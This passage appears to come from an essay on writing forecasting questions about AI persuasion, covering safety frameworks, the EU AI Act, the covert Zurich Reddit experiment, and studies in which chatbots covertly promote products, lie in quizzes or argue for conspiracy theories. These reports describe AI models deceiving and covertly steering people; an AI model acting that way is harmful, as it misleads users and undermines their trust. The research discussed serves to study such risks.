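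Many definitions of manipulation also require intent, which is hard to establish for a machine. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts how Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was checking the chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language in 2022 and came to believe it was sentient. Google did not intend to convince him of that, and it is hard to say whether LaMDA had any intentions. Jones and Bergen suggest asking instead whether misleading output depends on the AI's instructions or rewards. This is easier to test, because researchers can change the incentive and see if the output changes. The bookshop experiment did this by assigning sponsorship at random, so differences between the books can't explain why the AI praised some and neglected others.

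### What the official texts could settle

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out when the company thinks a model needs extra safeguards. A model reaches the "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation if its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably result in extra harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

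This wording could not settle a forecast by itself because it gives no number for "substantially" or "severe". Google DeepMind also calls the level exploratory and acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. When instructed to manipulate, Gemini 3 Pro raised the odds of people switching to the other investment fund by a factor of 3.4 compared with the cards, and the odds of them switching supplements by a factor of 1.4, but someone would still have to judge whether severe harm would follow.

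A forecaster can ask whether Google DeepMind will publicly report that a model has reached the level. A natural source is the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, which has a chapter on harmful manipulation covering the company's assessment against the level and independent external testing. But the framework doesn't commit the company to a public announcement. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to tell the relevant government authorities. The question writer therefore has to specify whether the question resolves NO if the company makes no public statement.

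The framework's "alert thresholds" are meant to give warning before a model reaches the level. Questions about them are harder to settle because the company may move a threshold that a model has crossed if it judges that the real danger is still distant. The level could change too. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, lists four versions since May 2024 and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. OpenAI has dropped persuasion as a category in its framework. A question should quote the wording in force when it opens and say what happens if the company changes that wording.

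The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on harm. As Akbulut and colleagues summarise Article 5, it bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when these cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". The article also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour. The ban probably wouldn't apply to the bookshop AI, however few people noticed what it was doing, because an unwanted novel is not a significant harm.

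Forecasters applying Article 5 themselves would disagree about the meaning of "significant" and "likely". Courts and regulators can settle that disagreement, so "Will an EU authority or court publish a finding that a company broke the manipulation ban by the end of 2028?" is a usable question. However, it is mostly about enforcement. A regulator with a strong case might prefer to use consumer law, where it would not have to prove significant harm.

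The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, according to Akbulut and colleagues. The code is less useful for forecasting than the Act because developers do the assessments themselves. Forecasters could use it to write a question about what a developer reported about its model, but not about whether the model manipulates people.

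### Two questions in place of one

"AI will manipulate people at scale" combines a claim about what AI can do to people without their noticing with a claim about how widely this happens. An experiment can settle the claim about ability:

> **Steering without notice.** Will the first eligible experiment published in 2027 find that an AI instructed to promote randomly chosen products raises the share of people who choose a promoted product by at least 20 percentage points, while fewer than 25% of the people who talk to it report any bias? An eligible experiment must randomly assign at least 300 adults to the promoting AI and at least 300 to the same AI with neutral instructions. It must use a publicly available model, show no labels or warnings, and ask about bias before revealing the promotion. Resolvers will use the main preregistered analysis and average the results if the researchers tried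 several sets of promotional instructions. If nobody publishes an eligible experiment in 2027, resolvers will annul the question.

A repeat of the bookshop results would resolve this question YES. The AI's lead over the neutral chat averaged about 24 points across the two unlabelled promoting groups, and about 18% of people in those groups reported bias. The averaging rule matters because the AI that hid its aim led by only 14 points, which on its own would have resolved the question NO.

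No experiment can show that this is happening to the public, so the claim about scale needs evidence from real products:

> **Steering at scale.** Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will a court or government regulator in the EU, the UK or the US publish a finding that a chatbot service with at least one million monthly users hid from its users that someone was paying it to favour a product, company, candidate or policy? The promotion must have occurred in the chatbot's own replies. The user count can come from the decision or the company's published figures. Settlements without a finding do not count, and later appeals do not change the resolution. If no such finding appears by the deadline, the question resolves NO.

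This version leaves out some conduct that most people would call manipulation, such as a companion chatbot making its users feel guilty for logging off. That would need a separate question that defines "guilty". This version would also resolve the same way whether there was no hidden promotion or nobody had caught it. Investigations take years, and most people in the bookshop experiment didn't know there was anything to report. A forecaster could reasonably give a high probability to the experiment question and a low one to this question, while believing that covert steering by chatbots will be common by 2028.

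## Experiments that research ethics permits, and what they leave unmeasured

Participants in the bookshop experiment risked nothing worse than spending an evening on a dull novel. People who worry about AI persuasion usually have more serious harms in mind, such as a chatbot that talks a widow out of her savings, draws a teenager into a violent movement or gets an engineer to hand over an employer's secrets. Researchers can't cause these harms to test whether an AI is able to, because university ethics committees review experiments on people and none would approve one that could succeed only by seriously harming a participant.

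Here is a question that ignores the problem:

> Will a published experiment show by the end of 2030 that an AI can persuade at least 5% of randomly chosen adults to hand over their life savings?

When research ethics rules out the experiment that would resolve a question, even a forecaster who is certain that AI has the capability should give a probability near zero. The question will either resolve NO by default or be annulled. A default NO is worse, because a reader may find a 1% forecast reassuring.

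### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view. Deltas are an attractive measure because posters aren't paid and are arguing about something they chose.

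*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous preliminary write-up, describes the method. Software randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received guesses about the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics that another model had made from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third version had extra training on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the AI wrote 16 replies, a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked that it wasn't harmful.

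The forum's users, its moderators and Reddit did not know about the experiment. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

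The team reported that the personalised AI won a delta for 18% of its comments, the generic one for 17% and the one with extra training for 9%, compared with 3% for humans. They ranked the personalised AI in the 99th percentile of the forum's users.

Those figures are weaker than they look, partly because nobody randomly assigned posts to human repliers. The 3% comes from whatever people happened to write. If a post draws 30 human replies and its author awards one delta, the human rate for that post is about 3%, even if the replies were excellent. The team also dropped 583 of its 1,061 posts because they later disappeared from the forum. If none of those posts had produced a delta, and the losses fell evenly across the three versions, the 18% would shrink to about 8%. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals that imply a similar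 overall rate, 137 deltas from 1,783 comments. A rate of 8% is still well above 3%, though the human figure might need a similar correction.

The AI was also free to invent a life story. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. A language model labelled 43% of them as claiming a personal, professional or social identity. The human repliers presumably drew on their real lives. The archive doesn't record which version wrote which comment, so outsiders can't reproduce the percentages either.

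The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after finishing it, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and obey the forum's rules, but the advice was not binding. According to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

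The researchers defended not disclosing the AI by arguing that the topic was important and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Disclosure would have ruined that study, but the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* shows that people can consent to covert persuasion. Its participants agreed in advance that they might see persuasive material, without learning the topic or when it would appear. That experiment ran on its researchers' own chat platform, so it could not show how bots affect an existing community. A study could test this on a forum whose moderators agreed to a similar general warning.

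### Whether a withdrawn result should count

The Zurich result should not have resolved a question about whether a field experiment would find AI more persuasive than people online by the end of 2025. The study has no final version, its human comparison isn't random, and nobody outside the team can check its persuasion rates. Rewarding forecasters for such a result would also give them a reason to hope that somebody runs another such experiment.

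Forecasters can still learn from the study. The university at first argued that the findings were too important to suppress, and unethical methods don't necessarily make results false. The random assignment supports a comparison between the AI's versions, and the small gap between 18% and 17% fits other evidence that personal information adds little. Someone forecasting a properly run study could reasonably raise their probability a little after reading the write-up.

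A published result that a journal has flagged is a harder case. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* describes a study in which a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. The study's authors later discovered that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and *Science* issued an expression of concern, a public warning short of retraction. The authors' reanalysis gave results of about the same size, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan reported reproducing the finding twice with students. Annulling a forecast question as soon as the journal issued its warning would have discarded a result that is probably right.

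A clause for both cases might read:

> A result counts only if its full methods are public, its participants consented (or an ethics committee expressly waived consent), and neither its authors nor its publisher has withdrawn it by the resolution date. If the publisher has issued a warning, resolvers will wait up to six months for a decision and then use the latest version.

Requiring only ethics approval would not have excluded the Zurich study, which the university's committee had approved, according to the write-up. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* objects that the team later switched to personalised replies without seeking further approval. Resolvers would struggle to check this, but they can easily establish whether participants consented.

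### Quiz games with real lies and small losses

Researchers can use a quiz to test deception because a false belief about, say, a swimming record does little damage. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans for *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Some questions were about the near future, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks, so nobody could look up those answers.

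Everyone earned £5, with £10 bonuses for the most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders. The AI persuaded people to choose its assigned answer more often than the humans did, whether that answer was true or false. Its lies made people less accurate and reduced their earnings, but at most they missed a bonus. At the end, the researchers revealed who the persuader had been and gave the correct answers, except to the questions about the future.

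A raw success rate from such a game is easy to misread because it counts people who would have chosen the assigned answer anyway. Suppose 70% of people get a question right on their own. A persuader who types only pleasantries will succeed 70% of the time when assigned the truth and 30% when assigned the lie. A forecast question should therefore subtract the rate at which people taking the quiz alone choose the same answer, or use the difference between AI and human persuaders with the same assignments.

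Quiz takers knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", but each had only one short session to judge whether it was. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an AI that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant.

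| Did people learn the right answer after each conversation? | AI that had always been right | AI that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Persuaded people 67% of the time | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an AI with a perfect record was no more persuasive than one that was consistently wrong. (The researchers treat the results, 38% and 48% respectively, as equally persuasive.) The no-feedback condition is closer to a scam, since the victim of a fake investment adviser usually gets no feedback until the money is gone. A forecasting question that says only "an AI that is consistently wrong" could resolve on either the 21% found with feedback or the 48% found without it.

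The quiz also made persuasion easier because the researchers deliberately chose questions that people found difficult. In a trial run, the average accuracy was 47%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. People have little reason to stick with an answer they are unsure of, but they usually have firmer views on whether to keep their savings.

### False beliefs, followed by a correction

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, went further and had AI argue for conspiracy theories. Each of 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked to an AI that argued either for it or against it. These are the average changes in belief when the researchers told the AI to argue *for* the theory:

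| AI | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, so its score is weak evidence of how well it could promote one if it tried. The last four models average 11.6 points and the best scores 23.2, so a question with a threshold of 15 points would resolve NO if it used the average and YES if it used the best score.

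After the final ratings, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first study, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 below. On average, people left more sceptical than they had arrived, which is a strong argument that such experiments can be run responsibly.

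These experiments are weaker evidence about corrections in ordinary life. Their corrections came immediately, from a source that knew exactly which lies to rebut, and began with an admission of deceit. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home may never be corrected. People forecasting radicalisation most need to know how long an uncorrected belief lasts, but the experiments can't show this because the researchers couldn't leave a group misled for comparison.

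The choice of participants also limits the result. In the first study they were undecided, starting at about 55 out of 100, and raising an undecided person to 69 is a much smaller change than recruiting an extremist. The experiments don't show whether the same AI could persuade a firm sceptic.

The researchers also could not ethically let people publish conspiracy theories, so they measured behaviour by having them write mock social media posts and rate how likely they would be to share them. Claude and Grok each increased the proportion of people willing to post in favour of a theory by about 9 percentage points, but neither increase was statistically significant. Arguing against the theories reduced that proportion by 24 points. The change in belief would have been a poor guide to how far a theory would spread.

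### Simulated persuadees

Researchers can instead use a language model to simulate the victim. Simulated victims are cheap, and they can repeatedly lose imaginary savings without anyone being hurt, but it is hard to find out whether they behave like people.

Researchers test how closely a model matches human participants by giving it the same material and comparing the results. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses real arguments whose human readers had reported whether their views changed. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) puts models through the stages of a human experiment, including one in which participants choose whom to follow.

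*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on validating such simulations, describes a test in which GPT-4's predictions of the effects found in 70 survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.94 with the real effects. That is high, but correlation measures only whether the predictions rise and fall with the real effects, not whether they are the right size. If four messages really moved people by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a simulation predicted 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Yet if a forecasting question asked whether each message moved people by at least 5 points, the simulation would wrongly answer yes for two of them.

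Simulating particular people is harder. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), every model failed to reproduce participants' starting views. When the researchers supplied realistic starting views, some models' belief changes no longer differed significantly from the participants'. This limits simulation as a substitute for human research, because researchers still have to ask people what they think.

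Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their belief after every message from an AI. Of 84 people, 44 barely changed their belief. The other 40 shifted a lot early and then moved partway back. To imitate this, the researchers built a simulated persuadee around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with a probability attached to each. A language model splits the persuader's message into separate claims, the network updates the beliefs that each claim bears on, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

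A language model then rated how human each conversation looked, from 0 to 100. Ordinary simulated persuadees scored 64.7, real people 80.0 and the network version 81.3. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error, and the scores reflect another language model's standard of what looks human, so they don't show that the simulation is more humanlike than real people.

The choice of simulation also changed which AI looked most persuasive. In response to a deliberately naive persuader, the ordinary version moved 0.076 towards the persuader's position on a scale from 0 to 1, while the network version moved 0.069 away from it. Two honest resolvers could declare opposite outcomes if they used different simulations. Developers could also train an AI to exploit the quirks of whichever simulation the criteria named.

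Better simulations would reduce these problems, but a more basic one would remain because researchers can check a simulated persuadee only against experiments they are allowed to run on people. A model might reproduce the results of every quiz and opinion survey and still be wrong about how a frightened pensioner responds to a phone call from a scammer posing as their bank. Simulations would be most useful for the experiments that ethics forbids, but nobody can validate them there. They are good for choosing which human experiment to run next, but they shouldn't settle a forecast question unless it is explicitly about simulated people.

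### What the safeguards do to the estimate

It is tempting to treat every permitted result as a lower bound, on the grounds that a criminal would face none of these restrictions. Some safeguards do make the AI look weaker than it is, but others make it look stronger:

| Safeguard | How it can lower the estimate | How it can raise the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | People expect persuasion and are on their guard | Volunteers are willing to listen, and researchers often pay them to |
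| Debriefing | Regular participants learn that AIs in studies may lie | People may relax if they expect someone to put things right |
| Low stakes | The AI can't exploit real fear or greed | Agreeing costs almost nothing |
| Excluding vulnerable people | The people who are easiest to exploit are missing | Only if the people left out are harder to persuade |

Debriefing people after the final rating can't change that rating directly, but it makes any later measurement of the false belief meaningless. Correcting people during the experiment, however, may change the ratings themselves. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, revealing the right answer after each conversation was associated with a drop from 48% to 21% in how often the consistently wrong AI persuaded people.

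Low stakes are the biggest problem with using these experiments to forecast financial ruin. People who give away part of a £1 bonus, as participants did in an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, may refuse to give away £10,000 after the same conversation, in which case the small-stakes result would overestimate how often people give up large sums. But a real fraudster can exploit high stakes by telling people they will lose everything unless they act now, which could make the small-stakes result an underestimate. Nobody knows how far these two effects cancel out.

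Leaving vulnerable people out of an experiment can barely change the average result while hiding most of the danger. Suppose an AI moves most adults by 10 points, but moves the 5% in some kind of crisis by 40. An experiment that excludes this group would find an average effect of 10 points, and one that includes it would find 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 40 = 11.5 points. The exclusion therefore makes little difference to a question about the average adult, but it leaves no evidence for a question about the worst cases, because none of those people were in the experiment.

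*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* provides the best evidence that a laboratory result can be far too *high*. The researchers measured open and covert persuasion about a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, on people from the same pool. One open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by 0.034. In a vote on the policy, those effects would have been worth about 21 percentage points and 1 point.

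Much of the gap exists because the covert AI seldom had a chance to make its case. Assignment to it raised the share of people who heard its side of the argument by only 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 among the people it reached, still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert AI also said less about basic income, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

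Even this more realistic test gives neither a clean upper bound nor a clean lower bound on how persuasive AI can be. The researchers chose a topic on which few people have fixed views, paid participants to keep chatting and added prompts about the economy, all of which probably helped the AI. They also told the AI to be restrained, gave it no special training in persuasion and warned participants that it might try to persuade them. A determined company could drop those limits, though its users might notice, since even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

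A result from an ethically permitted experiment is a lower bound for a claim only if every important difference between the experiment and the claim made persuasion harder in the experiment. Costello's 23.2 points is a fair lower bound on how far AI can move undecided American volunteers in one conversation, because a better prompt or model could only raise the maximum. It is not a lower bound on how much chatbots will move the American public, because most Americans will never ask one to defend a conspiracy theory.

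### Matching the claim to a study that someone can run

A question writer can apply the same reasoning before choosing a threshold:

1. Write down the feared act and what the person would lose by it.
2. Ask whether a researcher could let a volunteer go through with it. If not, choose the closest act that is safe, and name *that* act in the question's title.
3. List how the safe version differs from the feared one. A YES supports the larger fear only if the differences make persuasion harder in the experiment. A NO counts against the fear only if they make it easier.
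4. Annul the question if no eligible study appears, since silence from researchers says nothing about AI. (A prediction market can sometimes help pay for the study.)

For the three fears at the start, this might give:

| Feared outcome | Safe version to ask about | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A ruinous scam | An AI lies to volunteers to get back £10 that the researchers have just given them | Whether people would hand over their own savings |
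| Radicalisation | An AI argues for a false theory to undecided adults, who then receive a correction | Months of contact, firm sceptics and any step towards violence |
| Betraying an employer | Volunteers play employees of an invented firm and lose a bonus if an AI gets a password out of them | Whether a real employee would risk a job or prison |

In the scam example, persuasion is easier because the sum is small and was a gift, but harder because the volunteers are suspicious, so neither a YES nor a NO would settle whether an AI could talk people out of their life savings. If the AI got £10 from almost no one, that would be mildly reassuring. If it got £10 from half the volunteers, a bank would have good reason to run its own tests, but a headline about life savings would be unjustified.

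Forecast questions about the harmful acts people fear have to rely on events that researchers did not cause. One well-documented case, such as a court finding that a chatbot persuaded a customer to make a ruinous transfer, could resolve a question about whether such a scam has ever worked. It could not resolve a question about how often AI succeeds, because the record would not show how many people the same chatbot had failed to persuade.

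## Choosing the source, the resolver and the market rules

At the start of 2025, OpenAI published risk ratings for its models in four categories, including persuasion. The persuasion rating seemed ideal for resolving questions about AI persuasion. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey asking whether it would rise from medium to high by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collaborated on the analysis, 421 people took the survey and the median forecast was 40%. OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the question resolved as N/A and nobody got a score for it.

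The survey's other questions about OpenAI's ratings all resolved YES:

| Category | Rise in rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | YES | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | YES | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | YES | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | N/A | None |

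If the organisers had counted the missing rating as a NO, the median forecast on persuasion would have scored 0.16, as good as the one on cybersecurity. Low forecasts would have scored well because OpenAI had changed its documentation.

The organisers could have defended a NO, though. Metaculus' copy of the question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, asks whether OpenAI will have reported a model with a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on Persuasion", meaning a score before the company adds safeguards. OpenAI reported no such score, so the literal answer is no. But Metaculus annuls questions when one of their assumptions fails, and this one assumed that OpenAI would keep rating persuasion. A sentence saying how to resolve the question if the category disappeared would have removed the ambiguity.

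The copy shows an undated forecast of 15%, so some of the forecasters may already have known that the category was gone. Metaculus also hosted a version from a Harvard student group, where ten forecasters gave 41% in February 2025.

### Why OpenAI dropped the category

OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels of risk, from "low", for a category that was not yet a significant problem, to "critical", the greatest concern. "High" was just below critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, a critic of the change, quotes the old critical level for persuasion, which required content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interest. The wording doesn't specify how many people "almost anyone" is, and OpenAI did the rating itself, so people who forecast a high rating were largely forecasting the company's opinion of its own product.

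OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without specifying which ones it failed, and that many of the challenges it posed needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

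Excluding persuasion follows fairly naturally from the new definitions, since even a stolen election might not kill anyone. Critics doubted that this was a good reason to stop measuring it. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* agrees that society has to do part of the work, but argues that OpenAI must still do its share. It also reports a response from OpenAI's own model o3 that called the company's reasoning "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research topic. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be shifting its approach and might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

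The category has since returned, but without a rating. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks. It sets out three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version. The 2025 question would not work under the May framework, because it has no High rating for manipulation that a model could reach.

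### Planning for a source that changes

A question that relies on one organisation's rating needs a ranked list of fallbacks. For the OpenAI question, it might have read:

> The source is OpenAI's published rating for persuasion. If OpenAI renames the category or the scale, resolvers will use the rating that OpenAI says has replaced it. If OpenAI stops rating persuasion, three experts named below will decide by majority whether the evidence public on 31 December 2025 meets the 2023 definition of High, quoted in full below. If two or more think the evidence is too thin to judge, resolvers will annul the question.

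Each fallback has to resolve the original question. Google DeepMind's capability level for harmful manipulation would be a poor substitute because it covers another company's models and uses a different threshold. The criteria should quote the category's original definition in full, because a company that drops a category may also take down the page that defined it.

It can be hard to tell whether a company has renamed a category or replaced it. The 2025 revision moved nuclear and radiological risks out of OpenAI's weapons category, leaving one called "Biological and Chemical". The survey's weapons question still resolved YES, so its organisers must have accepted the narrower category as a continuation of the old one. That was reasonable, but a forecaster who was thinking about nuclear weapons might have objected. The revision also split model autonomy into three parts and removed the low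 and medium levels. These changes didn't complicate the autonomy question, because OpenAI had already rated o3-mini medium in January.

The possibility of annulment can change the probability an honest forecaster should enter. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures, and a model deserves a High rating in 40 of them. The company drops the category in 20 of those 40, perhaps to avoid embarrassment, and in 10 of the other 60. The question then resolves in 70 futures, 20 of them YES. The forecaster should therefore enter 29%, despite believing there is a 40% chance that a model will deserve the rating. Nothing about the OpenAI case shows that the company was avoiding a High score, but question writers can't rule out that motive in advance. That is a good reason to try an outside panel before annulling the question.

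Annulments are common enough to plan for. Of the 11 questions in the AI Digest survey, all written by people, one (9%) was annulled. Machine-written questions may do better. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, estimated in 2026 that about 96% of the 1,499 questions its AI agents had written were unambiguous and verifiable, a rate it found to be higher than Metaculus's. But FutureSearch resolved its questions within months, and a question that depends on one laboratory's study two years from now is riskier, whoever writes it.

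### Which version of a paper counts

A source can also change its answer. By November 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had revised the donation result that Clark quoted in June:

| Share of the £1 bonus donated | June version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 17.2 pp | 21.3 pp |
| Canvassers' effect | 6.4 pp | 6.6 pp |
| AI's lead, with 95% interval | 10.8 pp (6.4 to 15.1) | 14.7 pp (11.3 to 18.1) |
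| AI's effect divided by the canvassers' | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The main text of the November version doesn't explain the change. Both versions report the same number of conversations and people, so a change in the analysis is more likely than new data. Nearly all of the difference is in the AI's effect, since the canvassers' effect barely changed. A resolver could ask the researchers about the change, but shouldn't need their reply to resolve the question.

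The revision affects questions about ratios as well as those with thresholds in points. A question asking whether the AI was at least three times as effective as the canvassers would resolve NO on the June version and YES on the November one. Using the first public version gives a quick answer but locks in early mistakes. Waiting for journal publication can take years, and journal versions can contain mistakes too, as the correction to the GPT-4 debate study showed.

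A sensible compromise is to use the latest version that is public six months after the first one appeared. In this case, this rule would have used the November figure. Resolvers should save a copy that day, and the criteria should specify that later changes don't count. Some scores will rest on mistakes, but forecasters will know in advance when the answer becomes final.

### Who resolves on each platform

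Metaculus awards points for accuracy, and prizes in some tournaments. Manifold uses play money called mana. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, and there a share in YES pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents works roughly like a forecast of 30%. They settle questions in different ways:

| Platform | Who usually resolves | How a dispute ends | Use for a slow scientific question |
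|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Its staff | Users argue in the comments and staff decide | Good: staff can read a paper and annul if necessary |
| Manifold | The person who created the question | Moderators can overrule the creator | Good for testing a draft, but depends on the creator |
| Polymarket | Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit | Holders of a cryptocurrency token can vote | Poor: voters may know nothing about the subject |
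| Kalshi | The exchange, under the contract's rules | The exchange decides, under a US regulator | Possible, if the exchange will list the question |

The token vote is the riskiest of these for a question that needs judgement. In March 2025, a Polymarket question on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States resolved YES after such a vote, although the two governments had not signed a deal, and Polymarket gave no refunds. If token holders can get a widely reported event wrong, it is hard to trust them to distinguish a preregistered estimate from an exploratory one.

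Real-money markets give traders a reason to do research, but they often misprice unlikely events that are years away. Suppose a question about a persuasion study resolves in two years and has a 3% chance of resolving YES, but YES shares cost 5 cents. A trader who thinks the price is too high can buy NO for 95 cents, with an expected payout of 97 cents. That is a gain of about 2% over two years, while a savings account paying 4% a year would earn about 8%. The trader has no financial reason to correct the price, so it can stay too high for a long time. Paying interest on open positions helps, and so does letting traders sell early, if anyone is willing to buy.

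Points and play money avoid most of this problem because nobody gives up real savings to make a forecast. They also suit questions that interest only a few hundred people. A real-money exchange needs enough traders to make a profit, and few people want to bet on an effect size in a preprint. Real-money markets are better suited to public events, such as a court finding that a chatbot service hid paid promotion from its users.

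Manifold is useful for testing a draft question before the main one opens on Metaculus. Anyone can create a Manifold market in minutes, and traders who stand to gain from a loophole will look for one. A writer can post a draft, watch what people argue about, and rewrite the criteria before submitting the final version.

### The market that tried to persuade its own resolver

Manifold lets creators resolve their own questions, which made an unusual experiment possible in June 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had half-jokingly suggested testing for superhuman persuasion by having someone set out to resolve a market NO unless an AI talked them into YES. The writer of Manifold's newsletter tried this with human persuaders to get a baseline. The creator promised to try very hard to resolve NO and allowed bribery and most other methods, but not violence or other crimes.

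A couple of hundred people traded on the market, and many tried to persuade the creator. Some threatened to leave bad ratings. Offers of mana failed because the creator already had plenty. Others threatened to eat huge amounts of meat to spite vegans, or to donate to a politician they expected the creator to dislike. One user threatened to cut off his own toes. Friendlier offers included cat pictures, a giant game of hide-and-seek and supplies for an orphanage in Vietnam.

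The most persistent user wrote every day, alternating between aggressive and apologetic messages, and then came to meet the creator at a local forecasting event. He was pleasant in person, and the creator learned that he had a side bet on the market with his son. On the last day he argued that a YES would become part of his family's lore, while other users pledged money to charity. The creator fell asleep early, woke to many notifications and resolved the market YES. The donations came to about $4,000, though the creator thought roughly half might have gone to charity anyway.

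No AI persuader took part, so the result isn't evidence about whether AI is superhuman. It is also a weak human baseline. The creator had put the chance of giving in at about 20%, but had also said publicly that $10,000 in new donations would be enough. Someone less interested in charity might have refused, while a less patient person might have given in during the first week. Manifold's best-known trader set up a similar market and warned that he would be harder to persuade.

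Traders used donations, guilt and a good story to make YES more attractive to the creator. Nobody convinced the creator that YES was true, because the question had no factual answer. A study that used a short conversation followed by an agreement scale would have missed nearly all of this influence. The creator later suggested that an AI getting the same result with $30 of computing and a trinket in the post would be moderate evidence of superhuman persuasion.

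The market price was close to meaningless as a forecast. Traders who bought YES could make their prediction come true by donating, and traders who held NO lobbied for the opposite result. The creator noticed that more pressure from one side brought more from the other, so the result depended partly on which group cared more. If such a market used real money, someone with a large position could profit by bribing the resolver.

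### Panels and forecasts about panels

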